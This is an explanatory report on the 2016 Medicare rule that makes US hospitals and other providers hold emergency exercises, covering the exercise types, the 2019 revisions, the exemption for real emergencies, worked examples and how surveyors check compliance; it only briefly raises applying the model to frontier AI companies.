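# Required emergency exercises for US hospitals under the 2016 Medicare rule, and whether the model suits frontier AI companies

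## Why does the US government make hospitals hold emergency exercises?

A US hospital that takes money from Medicare or Medicaid must hold emergency exercises. Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Medicaid, funded jointly by the federal government and the states, covers people with low incomes. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, introduced the requirement in a rule dated September 16, 2016, and gave hospitals until November 15, 2017 to comply. Hospitals must test their emergency plans in exercises, analyze how they performed and revise the plans where needed. CMS applied the same rule, with variations, to 16 other types of health provider, including nursing homes, hospices and dialysis clinics.

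Most US hospitals are private, so the rule is also an example of a government making private organizations practice for events that may never happen. Lawmakers could ask the same of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### How Medicare payment gives CMS its power

CMS's power over hospitals comes from payment, while the states license them. In the Social Security Act, Congress lists requirements that each type of provider must meet to receive Medicare or Medicaid money, and lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who heads CMS's parent department, add others to protect patients' health and safety. These requirements are called conditions of participation. The final rule, *Emergency Preparedness Requirements for Medicare and Medicaid Participating Providers and Suppliers* (2016), sets out this legal basis and adds the new emergency duties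 to the conditions that hospitals already had to meet. The law calls some of the 17 types of provider "suppliers" and their requirements "conditions for coverage", but payment depends on them in the same way, so "provider" here means all 17 types.

A hospital can refuse the conditions if it gives up the Medicare and Medicaid money that comes with them. Most hospitals participate in one or both programs and must therefore comply, according to *Implementation Date Nears for HHS Emergency Preparedness (EP) Rule*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress.

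Hospitals that bill Medicare must all hold the same exercises, whether a county, a charity or investors own them. The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026) lists 5,121 community hospitals, about 82 percent of which are private. Nonprofit organizations own 58 percent of the total, investors own 24 percent, and state and local governments own the remaining 18 percent. The association defines a community hospital as a nonfederal, short-term hospital open to the general public, so the count leaves out 210 federal hospitals and several hundred psychiatric ones.

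The rule covers only the 17 types of provider that already had Medicare or Medicaid conditions to meet. CMS gave this as the reason when members of the public asked why the rule left out ambulance services and large medical groups. It also generally excludes assisted-living homes and the many outpatient facilities that take no Medicare or Medicaid money, though the Congressional Research Service notes that states and localities may have their own emergency rules for them.

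### What counts as an exercise

Much of the vocabulary of American emergency exercises comes from the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) doctrine for designing, running and evaluating exercises. The current edition, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), describes seven types of exercise. The table below lists the four that are discussions, followed by the three in which people act in real time. The seminar example, a new evacuation procedure, comes from CalHospitalPrepare's guide for California hospitals, *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill*. The other examples are invented and all involve one hospital beside a river that floods.

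| Type | What participants do | Example at the imaginary hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Hear a presentation on a plan or procedure | Managers learn the new evacuation procedure |
| Workshop | Write a plan, policy or agreement together | Staff of two hospitals draft an agreement to take each other's patients |
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss, with a facilitator, how they would handle a scenario | Department heads talk through a night when water enters the basement |
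| Game | Make decisions under set rules and see the consequences | Two teams divide the same few ambulances among the patients and compare results |
| Drill | Carry out a single function | Engineers switch one wing to generator power |
| Functional exercise | Coordinate and decide in real time while field actions are simulated | The command center handles a stream of flood reports, but nobody moves a patient |
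| Full-scale exercise | Deploy people and equipment in real time, usually with outside agencies | Staff carry volunteers downstairs to waiting county ambulances |

The types of exercise differ greatly in the resources they need and the problems they can reveal. A tabletop exercise needs a room, a scenario and an experienced facilitator, who reminds participants that nobody will blame them for their decisions. It can reveal that two departments have different ideas of who orders an evacuation, but not that a stretcher does not fit round the turn in the stairs. In a functional exercise, controllers feed in events from a prepared list while evaluators compare the staff's actions with the plan. A full-scale exercise adds real movement, and FEMA's doctrine describes it as typically the most complex and resource-intensive type. FEMA advises organizations to build up over several years, with each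 exercise harder than the last.

Organizations use two documents to turn the lessons of an exercise into changes. The after-action report describes what went well in the exercise or a real emergency, what needs improvement, and how far the organization met its objectives. The improvement plan lists corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline, so that someone can track them until they are finished. At the imaginary hospital, the after-action report might record that the night staff on two floors never received the evacuation call because the phone list was a year old. The improvement plan might then assign the nursing director to correct the list by March 1 and the emergency manager to test it with an unannounced call in April.

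A hospital's legal duty to hold exercises comes from CMS, which pointed providers to HSEEP for guidance on planning them. HSEEP itself places no legal duty on hospitals. According to a FEMA notice in the Federal Register (2026), the program is still in use and certain FEMA grants require recipients to submit its after-action forms, but those recipients are state, local and tribal governments, and FEMA expects only about 253 of them to respond.

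### From disasters to a rule

CMS proposed the rule on December 27, 2013, after more than a decade of disasters that had tested American health care. *Emergency Preparedness Requirements for Medicare and Medicaid Participating Providers and Suppliers* (2013) lists the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax attacks that followed, the Gulf Coast hurricanes of 2005, the Midwestern floods of 2008, the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, the tornadoes and floods of 2011, and Hurricane Sandy in 2012. CMS reviewed its existing requirements and found that they did not oblige providers to coordinate with the rest of the local health system, plan for contingencies or train staff. It considered the mix of federal, state and local rules and private accreditation standards a "regulatory patchwork" that fell far short of what was needed.

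Some of the most telling evidence came from the department's inspector general, who had studied how nursing homes fared in the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005. Nationwide, 94 percent of homes met the federal requirements for emergency plans and 80 percent met those for emergency training, and the rates in the Gulf states were similar. Yet homes there ran into trouble whether they evacuated or stayed put. Transport companies did not honor their contracts, food and water ran short, and the facilities meant to take residents in were unavailable or unready. Regulators could infer little from high compliance about whether a home could move its residents in a storm. A realistic exercise could in principle expose some of these failures beforehand, for example by showing that a bus company would have trouble supplying all the homes it had promised vehicles to on the same morning.

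CMS also cited researchers who had measured readiness by running a tabletop exercise on a hypothetical smallpox outbreak in several parts of California. They found wide differences in how long public health officers took to learn of three suspicious cases and to recognize that the cases were related. CMS believed that the results would be similar in most states.

The case was weaker for hospitals themselves. The proposal summarized a 2007 assessment by the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, based on conversations with 133 health officials and hospital professionals from every state. The center found that hospitals had become significantly better prepared since 2002, when a federal grant program for hospital preparedness began, and that their exercises had become more frequent and better. CMS argued that one consistent federal approach was still needed,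 as other government and expert reports had urged.

CMS received nearly 400 comments, most of which supported the proposal. Opponents argued that hospitals were already prepared, that the rule would duplicate the standards of the Joint Commission, the largest private accreditor of hospitals, and that providers could not take on new duties without new money. CMS rejected the first objection, replied to the second that it had the authority to set its own conditions whatever a private body required, and went ahead. By then it could also point to newer threats, such as Ebola. The 2014 cases had led health workers to complain that they lacked procedures, training and practice with protective equipment.

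The agency did loosen some details of the rule in response to comments. CMS (2016) announced the final rule on September 8, shortly after severe floods in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and listed the changes. The agency dropped a requirement for extra hours of generator testing, let providers choose the form of their second yearly exercise, and allowed hospitals in a larger health system to join a single program for the whole system.

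### The four parts of the rule

Exercises are the last of the rule's four parts, and they make sense only alongside the other three. A provider begins by assessing its risks and writing an emergency plan to match. CMS requires an "all-hazards" assessment, in which the provider focuses on abilities it would need in many kinds of emergency and pays most attention to the hazards likely in its area. These hazards include storms, power failures, cyberattacks and interruptions in the supply of food or water.

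The second part is the policies and procedures that put the plan into practice. For a hospital, these include evacuation, sheltering in place, tracking patients and staff, and arranging for other hospitals to take its patients. The third part is a communication plan, with contact details for staff, patients' physicians, other hospitals and emergency officials, and a backup way to reach staff and officials if the phones fail. The fourth part is training and testing, in which staff learn the procedures and the provider holds exercises to find gaps in its plans and policies. Each provider writes its scenarios from its own risk assessment, so a hospital in Florida can rehearse for a hurricane and one in Oklahoma for a tornado under the same rule.

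Some commenters thought CMS's proposal was too detailed, while others complained that it treated very different facilities alike. CMS replied that very specific rules go out of date as technology and threats change, and that very broad ones may achieve nothing. It therefore required the same four parts of everyone but varied their contents by type of provider. CMS also widened its definition of an emergency. The 2013 version covered only events that lead a public official to declare a state of emergency, but the final version also covers events within a single facility, such as a fire or a failed computer system. Planning for recovery afterwards remained optional.

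### Who already had to hold exercises

The exercises were not new to most hospitals. Of the 4,793 hospitals in Medicare when CMS wrote the final rule, the Joint Commission accredited 3,448, or 72 percent, and it already expected them to test their emergency plans twice a year. The Healthcare Association of New York State's *2016 Final Emergency Preparedness CMS Rule vs. Joint Commission Requirements* (2016) compares the Joint Commission's 2016 standards with the new rule. Under those standards, a hospital had to activate its plan twice a year at each site the plan covered, though a real emergency could take the place of an exercise. If the site had a role in its community's response plan, at least one of the two had to be a community-wide exercise. The hospital had to appoint someone whose only job during the exercise was to watch and record what could be improved, and then change its plan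 in response.

These standards were stricter than the later federal rule in one respect, since CMS accepts a tabletop discussion as the second exercise. CMS assumed that the testing requirement would create no extra paperwork for accredited hospitals, though it expected them to need new written policies in a few areas, including the use of volunteers and agreements with other hospitals to take patients. The main change for accredited hospitals was that the exercises, which a private body's standards had already required, became a federal condition of payment.

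Other providers started from very different positions, as CMS found when it compared the new duties with the old ones:

| Provider | Duty to test emergency plans before the 2016 rule |
|---|---|
| 3,448 hospitals with Joint Commission accreditation | Two tests a year, with analysis and revision of the plan |
| 1,345 other hospitals | None in CMS's own conditions, which dealt with matters such as emergency power, lighting, gas and water |
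| 119 Programs of All-Inclusive Care for the Elderly | One test a year, with a written evaluation |
| 412 inpatient hospices | Periodic rehearsal with staff, but no yearly minimum |
| 3,989 outpatient hospices | None, and no duty to have an emergency plan |
| 377 psychiatric residential treatment facilities for young people | None, and no duty to have an emergency plan |
| Community mental health centers | None, and no emergency preparedness requirements of any kind |

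Hospitals sometimes held exercises without being required to. CMS cited a 2006 study of 678 hospitals, 88 percent of which took part in community-wide drills and exercises. It also expected that most of the hospitals without Joint Commission accreditation, and most of the psychiatric facilities, already ran some kind of drill. For the psychiatric facilities, CMS based this on its general experience, not a count.

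The mandate was therefore newest for providers other than hospitals. Outpatient hospices alone outnumbered the hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, and one commenter told CMS that hospices had rarely taken part in local, state or federal emergency planning and would have to build those connections from scratch. In the weeks before the deadline, the Congressional Research Service similarly wrote that hospitals might not face a steep learning curve, but that outpatient facilities in particular could find the rule harder to meet.

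## What must a hospital do each year?

Section 482.15(d)(2) of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a hospital to test its emergency plan at least twice a year. One test must be a full-scale exercise with the surrounding community or, when no community exercise is accessible, a functional exercise at the hospital. The hospital chooses the form of the other test. It must then analyze how it responded, keep records, and revise the plan "as needed". CMS last amended the section in 2019, and the wording was still in force in February 2026.

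CMS calls the full-scale or functional test the "required" exercise and the test that the hospital chooses the "exercise of choice". Hospitals must hold both, so "main exercise" is a clearer name for the first.

### The testing clause, part by part

The main exercise should show whether a hospital's plan fits with those of the local and state authorities, according to CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix Z* (2021), its guidance to surveyors on interpreting the emergency preparedness rules. CMS sets no minimum number of participating organizations, though it recommends that local or state emergency officials take part. It also leaves "community" undefined because agencies and providers differ so much from place to place. A community can be a rural county or a region covering several states.

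Before a hospital concludes that no community exercise is accessible, CMS expects it to ask state and local agencies and, where appropriate, its health care coalition. A coalition is a regional group of hospitals, emergency services and health agencies that plan and exercise together. If the hospital then exercises alone, surveyors ask for a record of whom it contacted, when, and why it could not join in. CMS acknowledges that large exercises with many agencies may happen only every three to five years. In other years, a hospital can hold a functional exercise by itself or organize a small community exercise with its neighbors. In CMS's example, a hospital, a nursing home, a dialysis clinic and a home health agency jointly work through a long interruption of dialysis and home care.

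A community exercise is suitable only if its scenario appears in the provider's risk assessment and adequately tests the provider's procedures. CMS gives the example of a county exercise about a multiple-car accident in which helicopters transfer the injured. A nursing home or dialysis clinic might have no part in such an emergency, so it could record why the exercise was unsuitable and run its own instead. CMS strongly recommends joining community exercises about outbreaks of new infectious diseases, which could affect every provider in the area.

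The exercise of choice can be another full-scale or functional exercise, a mock disaster drill, a tabletop exercise or a workshop. The regulation also allows other types, since the exercise "may include, but is not limited to" those listed. The requirements are most specific for tabletop exercises and workshops, where a facilitator must lead a group discussion of a narrated, clinically relevant scenario, using problem statements, messages or questions prepared to challenge the plan. A general conversation about the plan at a staff meeting would not qualify. The facilitator can be an employee or an outsider.

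The hospital must base its testing on its risk assessment, emergency plan, procedures and communication plan. In its guidance, CMS says that a provider should not test the same scenario year after year, and that a hospital with several campuses must account for the risks of each one. CMS does not specify how many staff, how much equipment or how many patients an exercise must involve. It strongly encourages leaders and department heads to participate, and suggests rotating the rest of the staff so that everyone eventually takes part.

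The duty to analyze, document and revise applies to real emergencies as well as exercises. The regulation sets no pass mark, so a hospital whose staff lose track of ten patients during an exercise still complies if it analyzes the failure, keeps the record and corrects the plan. It must document every exercise, even one that goes perfectly. The testing clause does not require the hospital to send its results to CMS or to bring in an outside evaluator.

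CMS has changed how it counts a year. In early answers to providers, it counted from the date of the last exercise or emergency and rejected the calendar year. The earthquake-drill campaign ShakeOut posted those answers as *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About CMS Emergency Preparedness Regulation*. CMS later let each provider choose its own 12-month cycle, such as a calendar or fiscal year.

### What changed in 2019

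The 2016 rule required nearly all providers to hold two exercises a year. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Regulatory Provisions To Promote Program Efficiency, Transparency* (2019), which took effect on November 29 of that year, reduced the requirement to one for outpatient providers, such as surgery centers and dialysis clinics. Inpatient providers, such as hospitals and nursing homes, must still hold two.

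| Duty | 2016 rule, inpatient and outpatient | 2019 rule, inpatient | 2019 rule, outpatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | Two a year | Two a year | One a year |
| Main exercise | Every year: full-scale with the community, or at the facility if no community exercise is accessible | Every year: full-scale with the community, or functional at the facility if no community exercise is accessible | Every two years: full-scale with the community, or functional at the facility if no community exercise is accessible |
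| Exercise of choice | Every year: a second full-scale exercise or a tabletop exercise | Every year: full-scale, functional, drill, tabletop or workshop | In the years between main exercises: full-scale, functional, drill, tabletop or workshop |
| Effect of a real emergency | No main exercise for one year after it begins | Provider skips its next main exercise | Provider skips its next main exercise |
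| Review of the emergency plan | Every year | Every two years, but every year for nursing homes | Every two years |
| Staff training after the initial course | Every year | Every two years, but every year for nursing homes | Every two years |

A few providers have lighter duties. Organ procurement organizations, for example, need only a tabletop exercise or workshop each year. Comprehensive outpatient rehabilitation facilities follow the usual outpatient schedule of one exercise a year, with a main exercise every second year, according to the current text of the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

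Hospitals must still hold the same number of exercises, but they have more types to choose from and must review their plans half as often. CMS also no longer requires hospitals to document their efforts to contact emergency officials as part of their planning, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) did, though they must still have a process for cooperating with those officials. A hospital that holds its main exercise alone still needs evidence that it looked for a community exercise, because surveyors ask for it.

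### Does the law require HSEEP and after-action reports?

Section 482.15 uses several of HSEEP's names for types of exercise, but it does not adopt FEMA's method for designing and evaluating them. Nor does it mention HSEEP, after-action reports or improvement plans. The common description of the rule, that hospitals must hold "HSEEP-style exercises" and write after-action reports, is roughly what CMS encourages but overstates what the law requires.

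Only the regulation legally binds hospitals. The preamble to a rule, where CMS explains its intentions and answers public comments, can help readers interpret unclear wording. In Appendix Z, CMS tells surveyors how to apply the regulation, but it cannot use this guidance to add new duties. Hospitals still have good reason to follow the guidance because surveyors work from it.

CMS's statements about HSEEP are hard to reconcile. In the 2019 preamble, CMS wrote that it had tried to align its terms with HSEEP's in both the 2016 and 2019 rules. Some commenters still found the terms confusing. One complained that CMS used "functional" and "full-scale" interchangeably, and suggested requiring an "operations-based exercise", HSEEP's collective name for drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises. CMS refused, saying that a drill would then count as a main exercise, which it did not intend.

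About 18 months later, CMS accepted drills for the main exercise after all. In Appendix Z, it wrote that providers need not conduct a full-scale exercise as HSEEP defines it. They could use "any operations-based exercise (drill, functional, or full-scale exercise)" that simulates a response to an emergency affecting the provider and its community. A provider at risk of wildfires could even use a fire drill as its main exercise one year, though CMS encouraged it to choose another hazard the next. *Updated Guidance for Emergency Preparedness*, the CMS memo that introduced the revised appendix, linked the new definitions to the wider range of exercises allowed in 2019. But the 2019 rule had added drills only to the exercise of choice.

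CMS's guidance is also internally inconsistent. *Guidance related to Emergency Preparedness* (2020), a CMS memo on the COVID-19 pandemic, lists the mock disaster drill as an "exercise of choice only." CMS revised the memo in June 2021 and May 2022, after the new appendix came out. A hospital that used a drill as its main exercise could cite Appendix Z in its defense, but the regulation and its preamble would count against it. A hospital can avoid this problem by running a functional exercise instead.

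CMS's references to HSEEP were also out of date. The 2021 appendix still linked to the April 2013 edition, although FEMA had published a new one in 2020.

For after-action reports, most of CMS's guidance is advice. Providers "may" carry out an after-action review, in which leaders, department heads and critical staff discuss the exercise and record its lessons. The resulting report should cover at least five points:

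- what was supposed to happen
- what did happen
- what went well
- what the provider could do differently or improve
- a plan, with timelines, for making the improvements

CMS uses firmer language for a provider that skips an exercise because of a real emergency, saying it "must" complete an after-action review and work corrective actions into its program. The regulation contains only a general duty to analyze, document and revise, a duty that a short memo could satisfy.

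The rule is weaker than HSEEP on correcting problems. Its testing clause sets no owners or deadlines for corrective actions and requires only that the hospital revise its emergency plan as needed. If an exercise showed that the backup generator could not run the elevators, the hospital would have to change its plan, perhaps by assigning staff to carry patients down the stairs, but the testing clause would not require it to buy a larger generator. The hospital would not have to test the new arrangement either, though CMS suggests using a later exercise to check whether a correction works.

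### When a real emergency replaces an exercise

A hospital that activates its emergency plan in a real emergency may skip its next main exercise. It must still hold its exercise of choice, and it must analyze and document the emergency as it would an exercise. A hospital that monitors a storm without activating its plan does not qualify for the exemption. A hospital that activates its plan for two emergencies in the same 12-month cycle may still skip only one main exercise.

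The hospital also needs written proof. CMS accepts many kinds, including staff alerts, patient transfer records, meeting minutes and reports from the incident command, the team that directs the hospital's response. A waiver under section 1135 of the Social Security Act, which relaxes certain federal requirements during a declared emergency, can also serve as proof.

The president declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13, 2020, and many providers activated their emergency plans. CMS issued its first instructions on the exemption that September. *Guidance related to the Emergency Preparedness Testing Exercise Requirements* (2020) confirmed that these providers could skip their next main exercise but not their exercise of choice, which could be a tabletop exercise about the pandemic itself. Staff might discuss the supply of protective equipment, for example, or where to isolate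 patients.

The pandemic lasted longer than this exemption, which covered only one exercise. In revisions in 2021 and 2022, CMS told surveyors to count a plan that was still active as meeting the main exercise requirement for each further 12-month cycle. In one CMS example, an inpatient provider holds a tabletop exercise every January and its main exercise every November. If its plan stayed active, it could skip the main exercise in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but still had to hold the tabletop each January. If its last main exercise was in November 2019, the next could have been as late as November 2023, four years later.

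This leniency was defensible, since a hospital overwhelmed with COVID-19 patients was already using its plan every day. But the pandemic gave staff little practice at evacuating a building or coping with a power failure, and the exemption applied regardless of which hazard the hospital would otherwise have rehearsed. CMS encouraged providers to hold their main exercises anyway.

CMS withdrew this special treatment in May 2023. The public health emergency ended on May 11, and CMS's *Guidance for the Expiration of the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency (PHE)* (2025) gives the same date for the end of the related section 1135 waivers. Plunkett's *COVID-19 Vaccines Requirements to End May 11 Along With PHE* reported that the yearly full-scale exercise returned that day, along with the other emergency preparedness requirements. AHCA/NCAL, a nursing home trade association, told its members in *PHE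 Ending Impact on Emergency Preparedness Regulations* that CMS's new memo replaced the pandemic guidance on exercises. The ordinary exemption for real emergencies remains in the regulation.

### Exercises shared with other hospitals

The Code of Federal Regulations sets conditions for hospitals that join their health system's single emergency program. Each separately certified facility must have helped to develop the program and must be able to use it. The program must take account of each facility's circumstances, patients and services. The system also needs a risk assessment for each facility and one for the community.

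Each hospital must also prove its own compliance. A system of six hospitals could run one hurricane exercise for all of them if each hospital's risk assessment included hurricanes, but each would need records of what its own staff did and what the hospital learned.

Hospitals can also exercise through a health care coalition. CMS encourages this but does not specify how much a hospital must contribute. It asks hospitals that rely on a coalition for compliance to put the arrangement in writing. Coalitions and public agencies organize the wider event, but CMS warns that they will not have the resources to meet each provider's requirements. The hospital must pay for its own participation, make sure the scenario tests its own plan, and produce its own documents.

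The main exercise therefore depends partly on the state and local agencies that plan for disasters. CMS does not regulate these agencies, so it cannot make them hold a community exercise or invite a particular hospital. The functional exercise lets hospitals comply without the agencies' involvement.

### Two years at a 200-bed hospital

A hypothetical 200-bed hospital on the Gulf Coast uses the calendar year as its exercise cycle. It joins a county exercise each April and holds its exercise of choice each November. In September of the first year, a hurricane cuts the power and floods the ground floor. The hospital activates its emergency plan and transfers 40 patients inland.

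| Date | What happens | How it counts | What the hospital keeps on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, year 1 | Staff treat volunteers in the county's full-scale exercise about a chemical leak | Main exercise for year 1 | Exercise plan, list of participants, analysis and any changes to the emergency plan |
| September, year 1 | The hurricane strikes and the hospital activates its plan | Excuses the next main exercise, due in April of year 2 | Staff alerts, incident command reports, transfer records, after-action review and any changes to the emergency plan |
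| November, year 1 | Managers discuss a cyberattack in a tabletop exercise | Exercise of choice for year 1, still due despite the hurricane | Scenario, prepared questions, list of participants, analysis and any changes to the emergency plan |
| April, year 2 | The county holds another full-scale exercise and the hospital stays out | Excused | Proof that the hospital activated its plan in September |
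| November, year 2 | Staff practice moving patients from one ward in a mock disaster drill | Exercise of choice for year 2, still due despite the hurricane | Drill plan, list of participants, analysis and any changes to the emergency plan |
| April, year 3 | The hospital rejoins the county's full-scale exercise | Main exercise for year 3 | Exercise plan, list of participants, analysis and any changes to the emergency plan |

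The hospital holds three exercises in the first two years instead of four, and two years pass between its main exercises. In a similar example from CMS's pandemic guidance, an inpatient provider held a full-scale exercise in January 2020, activated its emergency plan that March and had to hold the next full-scale exercise in January 2022.

The order of the exercises would matter little. If the hospital held its main exercise each November and its tabletop each April, the hurricane would excuse the main exercise due two months later. The next would be in November of year 2, again two years after the last one. A second hurricane in October of year 1 would excuse nothing more, but one in September of year 2 would excuse the county exercise in April of year 3. The regulation doesn't limit how many years in a row a hospital can be excused, so one that activated its plan every fall might never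 owe a main exercise.

The hospital could learn from the hurricane through its after-action review. Suppose the review shows that nine patients arrived inland without a list of their medications because the computers were down. The hospital would need to change its procedure, perhaps by printing the lists whenever forecasters issue a hurricane warning. It could then use the drill in November of year 2 to test whether nurses can print and attach the lists in time. CMS recommends this kind of follow-up, but the hospital could legally use the drill to test something else.

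Besides running the exercises, the hospital must review and update its emergency plan, policies and procedures, communication plan, and training and testing program at least once over the two years. It must also train existing staff at least once in that period and give new staff initial training. In Appendix Z, CMS tells providers to keep proof of compliance for at least three years, although it also recommends in a note there that inpatient providers keep at least two years of exercise records. Three years is safer, because without proof that it had activated its plan, the hospital could not show a surveyor why it missed the county exercise in April of year 2.

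### The same two years at a surgery center

An outpatient surgery center in the same town has about half as much to do, with one exercise a year and a main exercise only every second year. Suppose it also joins the county exercise in April of year 1, and in September it activates its emergency plan, cancels its operations and closes until the hurricane has passed. CMS accepts records of a closure as evidence that a provider activated its plan, so the center can claim the exemption even if it treated and moved no patients during the storm.

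The exemption does not apply in year 2, when the center must hold only an exercise of choice, such as a tabletop discussion. The center may skip its next main exercise, which would fall in April of year 3. It would hold another exercise of choice in year 4 and return to the county's full-scale exercise in year 5, four years after the last. CMS works through the same sequence in its pandemic guidance. The center would hold no exercise in year 3, although CMS says it intends every provider to hold at least one a year.

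## Who checks, and how many providers fall short?

State inspectors or private accreditors visit each hospital, usually about every three years, and ask for records of its exercises. CMS does not instruct state inspectors to watch or grade the exercises. Nearly 41 percent of hospitals surveyed from 2022 to 2024 received at least one citation for emergency preparedness. That figure covers the whole rule, including requirements for generators and risk assessments. Problems with exercises are the second most commonly cited failing at hospitals, but the published summaries do not include a separate rate for them.

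### Who visits, and how often

CMS contracts with 52 state survey agencies to inspect, or "survey", providers against the conditions of participation. A hospital can instead choose an accrediting organization, a private body such as the Joint Commission whose approval CMS accepts in place of a routine state survey. CMS has also approved accreditation programs for other types of provider, including psychiatric hospitals, home health agencies and hospices, but none for nursing homes, so state agencies inspect every nursing home.

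CMS also checks the inspectors. State surveyors carry out "validation surveys" of some accredited facilities, and CMS reports the results to Congress. For nursing homes, CMS runs its own validation surveys at no fewer than 5 percent of the homes that state agencies survey each year, starting 10 to 30 working days after the state's visit. These details come from *Audits of Nursing Home Life Safety and Emergency Preparedness in Eight States* (2022) by the Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), which audits CMS and the providers that CMS pays.

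State agencies must survey nursing homes at least once every 15 months. Hospitals generally go up to three years between surveys, according to *CMS data highlights opportunities to advance emergency preparedness*, an article in HFM Magazine, a trade magazine for hospital facility managers. A hospital should hold six exercises in that time, but if it skipped one soon after a survey, it might not have to account for it until the next survey, almost three years later. If it kept exercise records for only two years, the minimum CMS recommends for inpatient providers, it might by then have no records from the first year.

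Actual intervals can be longer than the official ones. The pandemic disrupted surveys so badly that by May 31, 2021, 71 percent of nursing homes had gone at least 16 months without a standard survey. Money was short even before the pandemic. CMS replied to HHS OIG that survey funding had stayed at $397 million a year since fiscal year 2015, while complaint investigations had grown by more than 5,500 by fiscal year 2019. More complaint work leaves surveyors less time for routine visits. CMS added that many states could not match private employers' salaries. CMS does send surveyors every six months to a limited number of nursing homes with repeated serious deficiencies, under its Special Focus Facility program.

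The surveyors are rarely specialists in emergencies. In nursing homes, state agencies combine the emergency preparedness survey with a health survey or a fire safety survey. A health survey team must include a registered nurse and may include social workers, dietitians or pharmacists. Fire safety teams often come from the state fire marshal's office. The only qualification specific to the emergency part is a 24-hour online CMS course. Since 2023, surveyors have also had to take a yearly scenario-based assessment of their general survey skills.

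HHS OIG sent all 52 state agencies a questionnaire about how they assess nursing homes' emergency programs, and all of them replied (*State Survey Agencies Need Additional Guidance to Assess Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness*, 2025). Fourteen agencies described problems with surveyors' expertise in emergency preparedness. New surveyors often lacked it, and agencies lost it when experienced surveyors left. One agency said it lacked the experience to judge how well an emergency plan would work in an actual emergency. The questions were open-ended, so other agencies may have had the same problem without mentioning it.

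### What surveyors ask to see

State surveyors record each failure under a code. Emergency preparedness codes begin with E, and the code for exercises is E-0039. For each requirement, Appendix Z contains "survey procedures", which state surveyors must follow, and longer "interpretive guidance", which they may choose whether to use. Much of CMS's advice on good exercises, such as varying the scenario from year to year, is interpretive guidance.

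The survey procedures for E-0039 are short. HHS OIG lists four steps for the surveyor:

- ask the facility's leaders to explain how managers and staff took part in scheduled exercises
- ask for documents showing that the facility held the exercises the regulation describes
- if the facility did not join a full-scale community exercise, ask for the record of its efforts to find one
- request the facility's analysis of its response and evidence of how it updated its emergency program as a result

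None of the four steps involves watching an exercise. A surveyor could see one only if it took place during the visit, and would have no scale for scoring it. The provider's own staff, or outsiders it invites, therefore evaluate the exercise.

HHS OIG was more concerned about what surveyors do with the documents they collect. It reviewed the procedures for all 26 emergency preparedness requirements that apply to nursing homes and found that, for 25 of them, at least one procedure listed what to collect without explaining how to assess it. The exercise requirement was one of its two worked examples. CMS writes in Appendix Z that the purpose of exercises is to find gaps in an emergency program, but its procedures do not require surveyors to check that a facility's analysis identified any gaps or that the facility dealt with them. The procedures also do not explain when weak content justifies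 a citation.

Thirty-five of the 52 agencies told HHS OIG that CMS's guidance caused them difficulties, and many complained that it lacked detail. They described surveyors reaching different conclusions from similar evidence, and uncertainty about where the threshold for a deficiency lay. Suppose, for example, that a hospital's after-action report describes a flood exercise in one paragraph and concludes that "staff responded well". The hospital has held the exercise, written an analysis and found no reason to revise its plan. An experienced surveyor might ask how long it took to move the patients, or whether anyone tested the radios, while another might mark the requirement as met.

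HHS OIG based its criticism only on the compulsory procedures, not on the interpretive guidance, which has more detail on what a good program looks like. Some of the vagueness is deliberate, since detailed instructions would leave facilities less freedom to fit their programs to their own risks. The report concerned nursing homes, but CMS (2021) put the survey procedures for all types of provider into the same appendix, so state surveyors who visit a hospital face much the same problem. Accrediting organizations have their own standards and methods, which HHS OIG did not examine.

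The clearest case of inspections missing something important comes from Louisiana. Seven nursing homes there evacuated to one temporary shelter before Hurricane Ida in 2021, and the shelter could not safely hold all their residents. The state survey agency later reported that the homes' last three inspections had found no emergency planning deficiencies. At the time, the agency said that it was not responsible for assessing what the homes' plans contained, and that it was unclear who was.

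Some states go further than CMS asks. Eighteen state agencies told HHS OIG that they exchange information with other emergency organizations before a disaster, including three that share information about facilities' participation in exercises. Eleven had developed extra training or tools for surveyors. One teaches them to ask whether several facilities are counting on the same supplier. For example, if a town's only grocery store has promised to keep water for a nursing home, the surveyor considers who else will want that water. One state's law requires a team of agencies to review every nursing home's plan, judge whether it is feasible and request changes.

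HHS OIG recommended that CMS tell surveyors how to assess the contents of emergency documents, and that it encourage state agencies to share information. CMS agreed to both in February 2025. HHS OIG's page for the report still lists both as unimplemented, with the next update due in July 2026. CMS updated its public advice to providers in 2026, but according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Emergency Preparedness Provider Information*, the update did not change the regulations or the guidance for surveyors.

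### From a citation to a penalty

A surveyor who finds a failure cites it as a deficiency, and the provider normally has ten days to submit a plan of correction. In the plan, the provider states what it will do, by when, and how it will prevent a repeat. For a missed exercise, a hospital might promise to join the county's next one and make its emergency manager responsible for scheduling future exercises. The state agency then checks the correction by reviewing documents or visiting again. Up to this point, the process is much the same for hospitals and nursing homes.

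The penalties differ because Congress gave CMS more ways to punish nursing homes than hospitals. The table gives the usual federal rules for nursing homes and state-surveyed hospitals, from part 488 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations and CMS's State Operations Manual.

| | Hospital | Nursing home |
|---|---|---|
| How surveyors rank a deficiency | "Standard-level", or "condition-level" if it substantially limits the hospital's ability to give adequate care or harms patients' health and safety | Twelve grades, which combine how widespread the problem is with how much harm it has caused or could cause |
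| Fines | None for failing a condition of participation | By the day or by the instance |
| Refusal to pay for new patients | Not generally available | Available as a penalty, and compulsory after three months without substantial compliance |
| Loss of Medicare payment | Normally within 90 days if a condition-level deficiency continues, or 23 days if patients are in immediate jeopardy | After six months without substantial compliance, or 23 days if residents remain in immediate jeopardy |

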